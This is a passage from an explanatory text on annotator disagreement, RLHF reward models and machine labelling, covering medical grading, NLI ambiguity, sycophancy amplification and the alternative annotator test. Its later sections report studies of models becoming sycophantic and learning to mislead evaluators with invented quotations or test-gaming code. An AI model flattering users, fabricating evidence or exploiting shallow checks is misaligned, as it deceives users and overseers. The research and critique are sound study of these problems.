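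A different starting guess would not solve the problem, because the true explanation fits the labels worse than the one the method found. B and C wrongly labelled the same 20 of the 80 healthy eyes, or 25%. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have both been wrong on only about five. The method assumes independence, so it treats this much agreement as strong evidence that B and C were right. Its estimates also reproduce the counts in the table exactly, so a developer who checked how well the model fitted the data would find nothing wrong.

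Adding more annotators from the same clinic would only strengthen the wrong conclusion, just as more votes did not remove the Galaxy Zoo volunteers' preference for anticlockwise spirals. Recruiting annotators who trained elsewhere would help more.

### Predicting each doctor separately

Guan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how each doctor would grade a photograph, which goes further than estimating each annotator's error rates. Their training set had 126,522 retinal photographs. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded them on the five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, but only a few doctors had graded each photograph.

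The usual approach is to average the grades for each photograph and train a network to predict the average. Guan and colleagues tested such a network on 3,547 photographs with adjudicated grades, and it was wrong on 23.83% of them.

They then built a network with 31 sets of outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others combined. All the sets shared the part of the network that processes the image. They trained each set only on photographs graded by the doctor or doctors it represented. For a new photograph, the network predicted a grade with each set and averaged the 31 predictions.

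Finally, the researchers learned a weight for each modelled doctor. For each training photograph, they combined the predictions for the doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights to match the grades from the doctors who had. A modelled doctor's weight therefore increased if it predicted colleagues' grades well, and also if it made different mistakes from the other modelled doctors.

| Training method | Wrong grades on the test set |
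|---|---|
| Averaged grades | 23.83% |
| Grades corrected by a later relative of Dawid and Skene's method | 23.74% |
| 31 doctors modelled separately, equal weights | 21.86% |
| 31 doctors modelled separately, learned weights | 20.58% |

The best network classified about 115 more photographs correctly than the one trained on averages. The gain was smaller for the simpler decision of whether the patient had moderate or worse disease, where the error rate fell from 9.92% to 9.07%. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not help.

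A vote can use only the opinions of doctors who looked at the photograph, while this network estimates what all 31 doctors would have said. It also accounts for who gave each grade, so if a strict doctor calls an eye "moderate" and a lenient one calls it "mild", the network can attribute the difference to the doctors rather than the eye. More than half of the improvement came from modelling the doctors separately, before the researchers gave any of them extra weight. Correcting the grades first helped much less, probably because a few grades per photograph leave little to correct.

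The test was fairer than many because the researchers had removed from the training data all grades by doctors who helped label the test set. But doctors still get more weight for agreeing with other doctors. If nearly all of them overlook a certain kind of lesion, the network will predict that they do, and no weighting of those predictions will recover the lesion.

### Sentences with more than one reading

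The methods so far assume that each item has one correct label, so when annotators disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption on natural language inference, the task behind the MNLI dataset, in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected 50 judgments on each of 500 sentence pairs. Raters used a slider that ran from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". The researchers excluded 14 people whose ratings had little in common with anyone else's, along with people who had given too few usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

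One study tested whether annotators were making random errors around one right answer, in which case the ratings for each sentence pair should form a single bell curve. For each pair, it set aside ten ratings, fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to the rest, and checked which predicted the ten better. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them, the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force.

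The mixtures also predicted ratings that the researchers had set aside, so the clusters were not just accidents of the sample. One cluster could still be wrong, because a fifth of the raters might have misunderstood the question in the same way.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagreed because they lacked context. Raters judged pairs of single words, then the same words in full sentences, then those sentences with a paragraph of context. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. In the HealthBench conversations, by contrast, physicians disagreed more when context was missing. The researchers called their result exploratory because longer passages also take more effort to read, which may have made people less careful.

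Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels per item. Most of the items (3,113) were sentence pairs from MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI, on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These were the most contested pairs, so the changes affected only about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from.

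Two of the pairs show why the division of votes matters. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators thought it did, but 93 of the 100 new ones said it might or might not be true. In the other, a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and annotators judged whether it follows that the person is falling to safety. The original vote was again three to two in favour, but the new annotators split 50 to 50.

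More votes corrected the label in the first case. If 93% of people would give one answer, a majority of five annotators will choose the other about three times in 1,000, so a dataset of 10,000 such pairs would have around 30 wrong labels. In the second case, more votes only showed that no answer had a majority.

Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not use agreement to check the quality of the labels. They mixed in pairs on which over 95% of earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right. A separate group of annotators also supplied another 100 labels for each of 200 pairs from each dataset. The two groups chose each label in very similar proportions, which suggests that the disagreement came from the sentences rather than the particular people. Even so, the two groups' majorities differed on 6% of the contested SNLI pairs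 and 14% of the MNLI pairs.

Annotators can disagree widely even when a sentence has only one valid reading. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), annotators disagreed about sentence pairs for which typically only one label was correct. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of imagining a scenario other than the first one that came to mind. Keeping the full range of answers to such a question would preserve the annotators' mistakes.

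### Offensive language and the annotator's background

Annotators can also agree on what a text means but disagree about whether it is offensive. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites research in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academics. It also cites other studies in which annotators' political and racial attitudes correlated with which posts they called toxic.

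Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, used social media posts whose labels recorded both the annotator's racial group and the group the post was about (the target group). Their model learned one adjustment for each annotator group and another for each target group, and added the two. It reached an F1 score of 0.65, averaged across groups, while a model given only the target group reached 0.49. The models also differed in design, so including the annotator's group may not account for the whole gain.

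People in the same group also disagreed with one another. When the researchers trained their model on every individual label instead of one label per group, its F1 score over all predictions rose from 0.61 to 0.64. According to Xu and Jurgens, demographic differences do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, including natural language inference. One study they cite found that moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did.

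### Telling error, ambiguity and values apart

In a table of votes, a careless mistake, an ambiguous sentence and a difference of values can look identical. To tell them apart, developers need to collect more than one answer per person:

| Reason for the disagreement | Same annotator, asked again later | New group of annotators | After the developer clarifies the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Often changes the answer | Mostly gives the right answer | Some errors remain |
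| Ambiguous item | May go either way | Splits in similar proportions | Disagreement mostly disappears |
| Difference of values | Usually repeats the answer | Splits according to who is in the group | Disagreement remains |
| Perceptual bias | Usually repeats the answer | Repeats the error if the group shares the bias | Disagreement remains |

The last two rows are nearly the same. A doctor who always reads a certain kind of dot as dust answers as consistently as a person with firm views on which jokes are offensive. Repeating the question therefore cannot distinguish a perceptual bias from a difference of values. Outside evidence can, because a sharper photograph or a later examination could show that the doctor was wrong, while no such test exists for whether a joke is offensive.

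Asking annotators the same question again also shows how much of their disagreement is just inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. A single disagreement between two people is therefore weak evidence that they hold different views.

Developers can also ask annotators to explain their labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs and write an explanation for each label. The annotators later judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, supported its label. An annotator who rejects their own explanation has probably found a mistake. But if the others chose a different label and still accept the explanation, the sentences probably allow both readings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) could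 use the same data to separate the difficulty of each item from stable differences between annotators because the same annotators had judged the items in two rounds.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish three kinds of annotation task. Some have an answer anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, so disagreement means error. Others, such as labelling pictures, have clear rules but some ambiguous items. The rest, such as identifying sexist language, require annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small trial in which the developer checks whether clearer instructions would resolve each disagreement.

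However, instructions can also lead annotators to agree on labels that other people would reject. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make their annotators agree. The annotators did apply the rules consistently, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would have accepted.

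### Keeping every label

The simplest argument for keeping individual labels is that they can't be recovered from a pooled label. A dataset that records only the majority answer doesn't distinguish a 93-to-7 vote from a 51-to-49 vote. Developers also can't use it to model annotators separately, as Guan and colleagues did, or to hold some annotators out of training to check for personal habits. Storing a few extra columns costs almost nothing once the developer has paid for the labels.

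A stronger claim is that models should learn to predict the disagreement itself. Xu and Jurgens describe a gradual move from methods that estimate one hidden truth, like Dawid and Skene's, to models of individuals, groups and whole distributions of answers. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026), a recent example, used 35,108 tweets in which 23 trained annotators had looked for five kinds of moral content, such as care or loyalty. For each kind, an annotator could mark a tweet as expressing the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither.

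An ordinary language model that ignored who wrote each label predicted individual labels with an average F1 score of 62.6 out of 100. Adding three adjustable numbers per annotator, one for each possible label, raised this to 66.8. Giving each annotator a separate output layer raised it to 72.8.

These gains show that the annotators had stable habits, but not that all of them were moral perspectives. The version with three numbers per annotator did about as well when the researchers replaced the learned numbers with figures based on how often each person had used each label. Much of its gain may therefore have come from differences in how readily people reported any moral content, like the differences in criterion between doctors. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics or moral beliefs to compare with what the model had learned.

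The model was also worse at giving a single answer. When the researchers averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators, the version with separate output layers matched the pooled labels much less well than an ordinary model trained on those labels. Averaging had helped Guan's network, but all of Guan's doctors had graded retinal photographs for the same disease. Some of Ren's annotators had labelled no tweets in common, so the model had to predict how they would label tweets on topics they had not seen.

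### Acting on one answer

The main objection to predicting every point of view is that most systems have to act on one. A website must either remove a post or leave it up, and a clinic must either refer a patient or not. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that many applications need a single label and that their method has no good way to produce one.

Gupta and colleagues deal with this by keeping the predictions for each group separate until the end and then combining them with explicit weights. Suppose a post is about one of four groups, and the model gives an 80% chance that a member of that group would call it toxic. For the other three groups, the figures are 30%, 40% and 30%. With equal weights, the average is 45%, so a website that removes posts above 50% would leave it up. If the website gives all the weight to the group the post is about, it removes the post. The website can change the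 weights without retraining the model.

In their tests, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to the targeted group, because its members may better understand the harm. That choice is reasonable for racial abuse, but it did not follow from the data. A majority vote also weights the groups, according to how many members of each the developer happened to hire. Developers face the same choice when they average people's comparisons of chat-model answers.

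In medical diagnosis, there is little reason to weight groups by their stake in the outcome. Doctors' labels of an eye photograph are evidence about whether the patient has a disease, and the best weights are those that most often lead to the right diagnosis. The decision to refer the patient also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If 40% of well-qualified doctors see disease in the photograph, a clinic may sensibly refer the patient even though most see none, because missing the disease could leave the patient blind and an unnecessary appointment does much less harm. A single pooled label of "healthy" would hide the disagreement that justifies the referral.

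Explicit weights can also do harm. Gupta and colleagues warn that someone could use them to favour a group that already has the most influence, and call for developers to disclose the weights they use. Xu and Jurgens add that a model with few labels from a small group may fill the gap with stereotypes. The website would then give extra weight to a view that few members of that group hold.

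## Preference labels for language models

An annotator can choose a label such as "disease" or "spiral" from a short list, but nobody can list all the good answers to a request for a wedding speech. Developers of chat models therefore ask annotators the easier question of which of two answers is better. They then train the model on these choices using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

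An annotator's habits can have more influence in preference labelling than in ordinary labelling, because annotators' choices are used to train a reward model that scores answers no one has read. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used RLHF to build a model called InstructGPT. The method has three steps:

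1. Annotators write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train a language model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a new set of prompts, and annotators rank them. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward.
3. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

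The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two rewards into the probability that an annotator will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is one point ahead it is 73%, and if A is two points ahead it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The formula also works in reverse. If annotators prefer A with probability P, the fitted gap between the rewards is

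r_A − r_B = ln[P / (1 − P)],

the logarithm of the odds.

The third step needs a brake, because the reward model is most reliable on answers like those the annotators ranked. A language model that simply maximised the reward could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore maximise

average reward − λ × (departure from the original model).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model departs from the original. It measures how much more probable the new model makes its own answers than the original did, on a logarithmic scale. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much reward the model must gain to offset a given departure.

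### How far the labels stretch

About 40 contractors supplied the labels for InstructGPT. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts, and an annotator ranked four to nine answers for each one. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the rankings contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. These were not independent, since one misjudged answer affects every pair it belongs to.

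The third step used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels. The reward model, trained on a few tens of thousands of rankings, could score as many answers to them as training required.

The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If every pair has a better answer and the contractors err independently, this implies that each contractor picks the better answer about 84% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI had not screened and whose choices it did not use for training, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.

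Ouyang and colleagues also held out annotators, as Geva and colleagues recommend. They divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of contractors in the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the contractors shared. The result doesn't show that users shared those preferences, and the contractors often had to guess what a prompt's writer wanted.

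### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders know much less about the annotators behind current models. Public sources rarely show how labelling vendors assign tasks or what else the annotators have been labelling, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026).

Published agreement rates have not obviously improved since InstructGPT. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four people judged each pair of answers, and agreement averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. The answers being compared were different from those in the InstructGPT study, and two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one.

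Developers also depend less on human comparisons than they did in 2022. For Tülu 3, a family of models with a published training recipe, developers used another language model to judge the new comparisons. A later training stage rewarded answers that a program could check. In the market for expert labels, companies also pay professionals to write criteria for good work. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that human preferences may become less important, but still consider them central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

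### How training amplifies a weak preference

Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equal, annotators choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a well-fitted reward model scores the agreeing answer ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points, higher.

The best possible solution to the training problem in the third step has a simple form. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, the new probability is proportional to

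π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ).

An advantage of ln 1.5 therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/λ). With a penalty weight of 0.1, that is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The table shows the effect on a model that originally agreed with users 10% of the time and on one that agreed half the time:

| Penalty weight | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Model that agreed 10% of the time | Model that agreed 50% of the time |
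|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 20% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 46% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 86% | 98% |

In the first row, the second model agrees 60% of the time, the same rate at which the annotators chose agreement. In the last row, it almost always agrees. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases and correctly represents the annotators' preference as weak. The exaggeration comes from training the language model to maximise the reward rather than to match the annotators' proportions. Hiring more annotators with the same tendency would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

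The calculation assumes that training reaches the best solution, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that the answers differ only in whether they agree with the user. But when the user is wrong, annotators also have a reason to choose the answer that corrects the mistake.

Suppose the effects of correctness and agreement on the log-odds add up. On an easy question, annotators might prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one 80% of the time, which is odds of 4. When the incorrect answer agrees with the user, their liking for agreement divides those odds by 1.5, to about 2.7. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training then multiplies the model's odds of correcting the user by about 18,000, and the model nearly stops endorsing the user's mistake.

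On a hard question, the same annotators might recognise the correct answer only 55% of the time, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. Their preference for agreement then outweighs their knowledge, and training multiplies the model's odds of endorsing the mistake by about 8. They can therefore make a model more honest about things they understand but more flattering about things they don't.

### The formal analysis of agreement

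Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, for a given prompt, training increases sycophancy exactly when the average of e^(r/λ) is higher among the original model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones.

When the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. When it is weak, a few answers with very high rewards dominate the average, so agreeing answers can win even if they usually score lower, as long as the best of them score high enough.

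The size of the change also depends on the original model. If that model endorses a certain mistake once in 1,000 answers, multiplying the odds by 58 raises the rate only to about 5%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken belief to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

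They then had a language model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. A model was more sycophantic overall after full RLHF than before it.

These experiments support the link from reward to behaviour more strongly than the link from annotators to reward. The researchers did not observe any annotators, and a reward model might give a wrong answer the higher score simply because it cannot identify the right one. For evidence about annotators, Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which found that annotators tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

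Annotators might favor answers that agree with the user because agreeing seems kinder. They might also share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

They also derived the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example of otherwise equal answers, the amount would be ln 1.5, which exactly cancels the annotators' bias. Applying the correction requires detecting that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them. This is easy for a prepared set of factual questions but much harder for questions that annotators themselves get wrong.

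### Inconsistent annotators and the 18.6% figure

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that annotators have preferences to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers to a labelling question reflect no preference. In one exchange from a dataset of chat ratings, a user said hello and the model offered to help. The same person rated this exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

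Their most prominent result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They rated users' requests rather than comparing answers. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, taking 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of intended harm, so a small change in who does the rating will flip more verdicts than it would among ordinary requests.

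Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small labelling projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% seems to come from adding these two counts, so removing inconsistent annotators probably changed 11.3% of the verdicts.

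The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. For each annotator, the researchers compared the spread of ratings within a topic, such as self-harm, with the spread in random samples of that person's ratings. They counted a wide spread within a topic as inconsistency, but Li and colleagues had designed the prompts to vary in harmfulness. An annotator who gave 20 to a question about the research literature on self-harm and 90 to a request for instructions would look less consistent than one who gave 90 to every prompt about self-harm.

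The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments are biased towards leniency. But some of the supposedly unstable annotators may have been reading the prompts more closely, which could help explain the difference.

Pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words provide better evidence of instability. In one pair, both prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Their average ratings were 80 and 65, and 24% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to the first and 0 to the second. If these ratings had been used as training data, the model could have learned to treat one wording as more dangerous than the other.

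Whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model is still unknown, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

### Annotators under strain

An annotator's standard can also shift during the work, as the radiologists' accuracy did over a long day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained stress might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Their September 2026 paper sets out a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but has no data on this.

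Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a small shift in annotators' choices could have a large effect on the model. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If the choice would otherwise be even, the comforting answer wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. The resulting reward gap is only 0.12, but with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 it multiplies the odds of a comforting answer by 3.3.

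The numbers are invented for illustration. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who screen violent or abusive material, and it is unclear how many of them also compare chat answers.

The most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires records of who labelled what and when, which only companies and their vendors have. The proposed pilot would instead measure the style of three successive Tülu 3 model versions' answers to 200 prompts. It could show whether the measures of comforting language are reliable, but not whether tired or distressed people caused the style. The researchers note that another language model provided the preference ratings for the new comparisons used in that model's training.

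### Answers that annotators cannot check

When annotators lack the time or knowledge to tell whether an answer is right, they can reward only the features that make it look right, and training will make those features more common in the model's answers. This is a harder problem than fatigue or inconsistency, because tired or inconsistent annotators could in principle judge the same answer correctly at another time.

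In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained models on the question task with two different reward models. For the programming task, they imitated how people check code by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests.

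They then recruited 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, and ten students who could program. The readers had three minutes to check each answer against the passage, and the programmers had ten minutes to check each program. After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more accurate. They also approved more of the wrong ones:

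| Task | Reward based on | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The readers believed invented quotations and statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. An earlier version that passed 58% of the full set had often failed the evaluator's first test.

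The question-answering results are much weaker than they appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the passages had been cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so the reward could not depend on whether an answer was correct. Under these conditions, the model could not learn to answer correctly, and training could only make it more persuasive.

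Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, which used general chat preferences. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, which suggests that the missing text was the main problem. They did not repeat the test with people, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

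*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors. They say cutting long texts is common outside the largest AI companies. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

On that reading, the experiment still shows what can happen when a reward cannot depend on correctness, but not how often ordinary RLHF uses such a reward. The programming result is more reliable. About 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this and the other flaws explained most of the effect. The programming reward was a rule rather than a model of human preferences, so the result is mainly evidence that training can teach a model to exploit shallow checks.

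Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and note that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. Unlike hired annotators, who have instructions and can look things up, users may just click on what pleases them. In a 2025 account that Shapira and colleagues cite, OpenAI similarly blamed a decline in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

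### Getting better comparisons

Clearer instructions are the cheapest way to reduce disagreement between annotators, but they don't eliminate it. Contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions by searching the web, received a video and a detailed guide and completed a paid trial. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and they spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Even so, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's contractors. The instructions may still have helped, since WebGPT's questions could have been harder.

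Instructions matter most when annotators understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Defining the term might solve this, but the definition also has to match the developer's aim. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to prioritize helpfulness when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one OpenAI used to judge the result.

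Using specialists can reverse the effect of training as well as make it more precise. In the earlier example, annotators who recognised the correct answer 55% of the time made the model more likely to endorse a user's mistake. Specialists who recognised it 80% of the time would make the model much less likely to do so, even if they favoured agreement just as strongly. However, the developer would need specialists in every field that users ask about. Five of *WebGPT*'s 56 contractors supplied about half its data, and if a few specialists supplied a similar share in their fields, the reward model could learn their personal habits.

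Giving annotators more time also helps. In the reading task, people with three minutes per question were wrong 41–43% of the time even before RLHF, judged against answers that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. But even at ten minutes each, 33,000 comparisons would cost $550,000 if annotators were paid $100 an hour.

Written scoring criteria replace the question "which is better?" with several narrower ones, such as whether an answer corrects a false assumption or cites a real source. This leaves annotators less room to reward an answer just for being pleasant. Annotators using criteria can still disagree, as the HealthBench physicians did.

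A model can also satisfy the criteria without being right. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one written criterion was passing two tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed others. A longer list of criteria leaves fewer gaps, but the specialists writing it have to anticipate the mistakes. They can do this for familiar kinds of work, and they have more time to think when writing a list once than when judging thousands of answers. But they would probably not list a subtle error that they could not recognise in a finished answer.

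## Machine labels checked against a small human sample

After specialists write a list of criteria, developers increasingly use software to apply it to each answer. There are several ways to get labels without asking a person about every item, but people still make important decisions in each of these methods.

### Labelling without a person for each item

In weak supervision, people write rules that each label some of the items. Suppose a shop wants to find complaints about late deliveries among a million emails. One rule might label an email a complaint if it contains "late", another if it contains "still waiting", and another if the courier's records show that the parcel arrived after the promised date. Each rule makes mistakes and covers only some emails. A statistical model, often one related to Dawid and Skene's, combines the rules and gives each email a probability of being a complaint.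 The developer then trains an ordinary model on the emails, using these probabilities as labels. This second model can recognise complaints that no rule covers, because it learns from the rest of the wording.

An employee can write a dozen rules in an afternoon and correct thousands of labels by changing a single rule. But rules can share a bias, just as annotators can. Two rules that both look for the word "late" will both mislabel an email whose sender mentions writing late at night. The courier's records are more useful than another keyword because they come from outside the email.

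A large language model can label items directly from written instructions. People define the classes, write the instructions and decide whether the results are good enough. People also wrote most of the text the model learned from, so the model may share their misconceptions.

AI feedback extends this to preference labels. A model receives two answers and a written principle, such as "choose the less harmful answer", and picks one of the answers. The developer trains a reward model on these choices instead of human comparisons. Anthropic described a version of the method in 2022 and called it constitutional AI, after the list of principles. Anyone can read the principles, which is an advantage over the unwritten habits of 40 contractors. But the few people who write them influence every comparison, and the model has to decide what a word like "harmful" means in hard cases.

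Developers can also choose tasks whose answers software can verify. They can run a program against a set of tests, compare a calculated answer with the known result, or use a proof checker to confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. But people still choose what to verify. If every test of a sorting program uses a list that is already in order, a program that returns the list unchanged will pass. A proof checker covers every step of the proof, but somebody has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

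Many tasks have no such check. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) contrasts code and mathematics with judging response quality, where human judgment defines the correct label. For such tasks, a developer who wants to use a machine annotator has to compare its labels with human ones.

### The alternative annotator test

Researchers often report how well a model matches the majority vote of several people. A figure of 80% is hard to interpret by itself, because the people might match their own majority only 75% of the time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed asking whether the model represents the group better than one of its members does. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

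1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the model, and how many chose the same label as the annotator set aside.
2. Work out the share of items on which the model did at least as well as that annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus ε, an allowance for the model's lower cost.
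4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model matches the group better than annotator A does on 15 of 100 items, A does better on 20, and they tie on 65. The model then does at least as well as A on 80% of items, and A does at least as well as the model on 85%. If ε is 0.2, the model's 80% has to be significantly above 65%, and it is. If ε is 0.1, it has to be significantly above 75%, and 100 items are too few to show that it is.

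Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts, because experts cost more to replace. The allowance is therefore largest when a model replaces experts. With ε above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly every model failed. A pass means that the model's labels are good enough for the price, but they may still be worse than an expert's.

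The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets and reported that 25 of the 56 combinations passed. At least one model passed on each of eight datasets, but none passed on the other two, which involved comparing chatbot conversations and rating summaries. Results also varied within a dataset. With photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but had trouble with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

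Mistral's small model passed on the question of whether summaries were consistent with the original text, but this pass looks undeserved. People gave the top score 89% of the time on this question, and the model also gave mostly top scores. Over the whole set of summary ratings, the correlation between its scores and the human ones was only 0.12. A model can do well on such a question without telling good summaries from bad. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer labels.

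The original test requires the same people to label every item, which they did not do in 11 of the 20 datasets in Omar's study. The newer test, by some of the same researchers, draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures whether agreement falls. The model passes if disagreement rises by less than 10%, allowing for chance. Of 201 model-dataset pairs, 71 passed (35%). The number rose to 95 (47%) when the researchers counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods, though picking the best of several results also makes passing by chance more likely.

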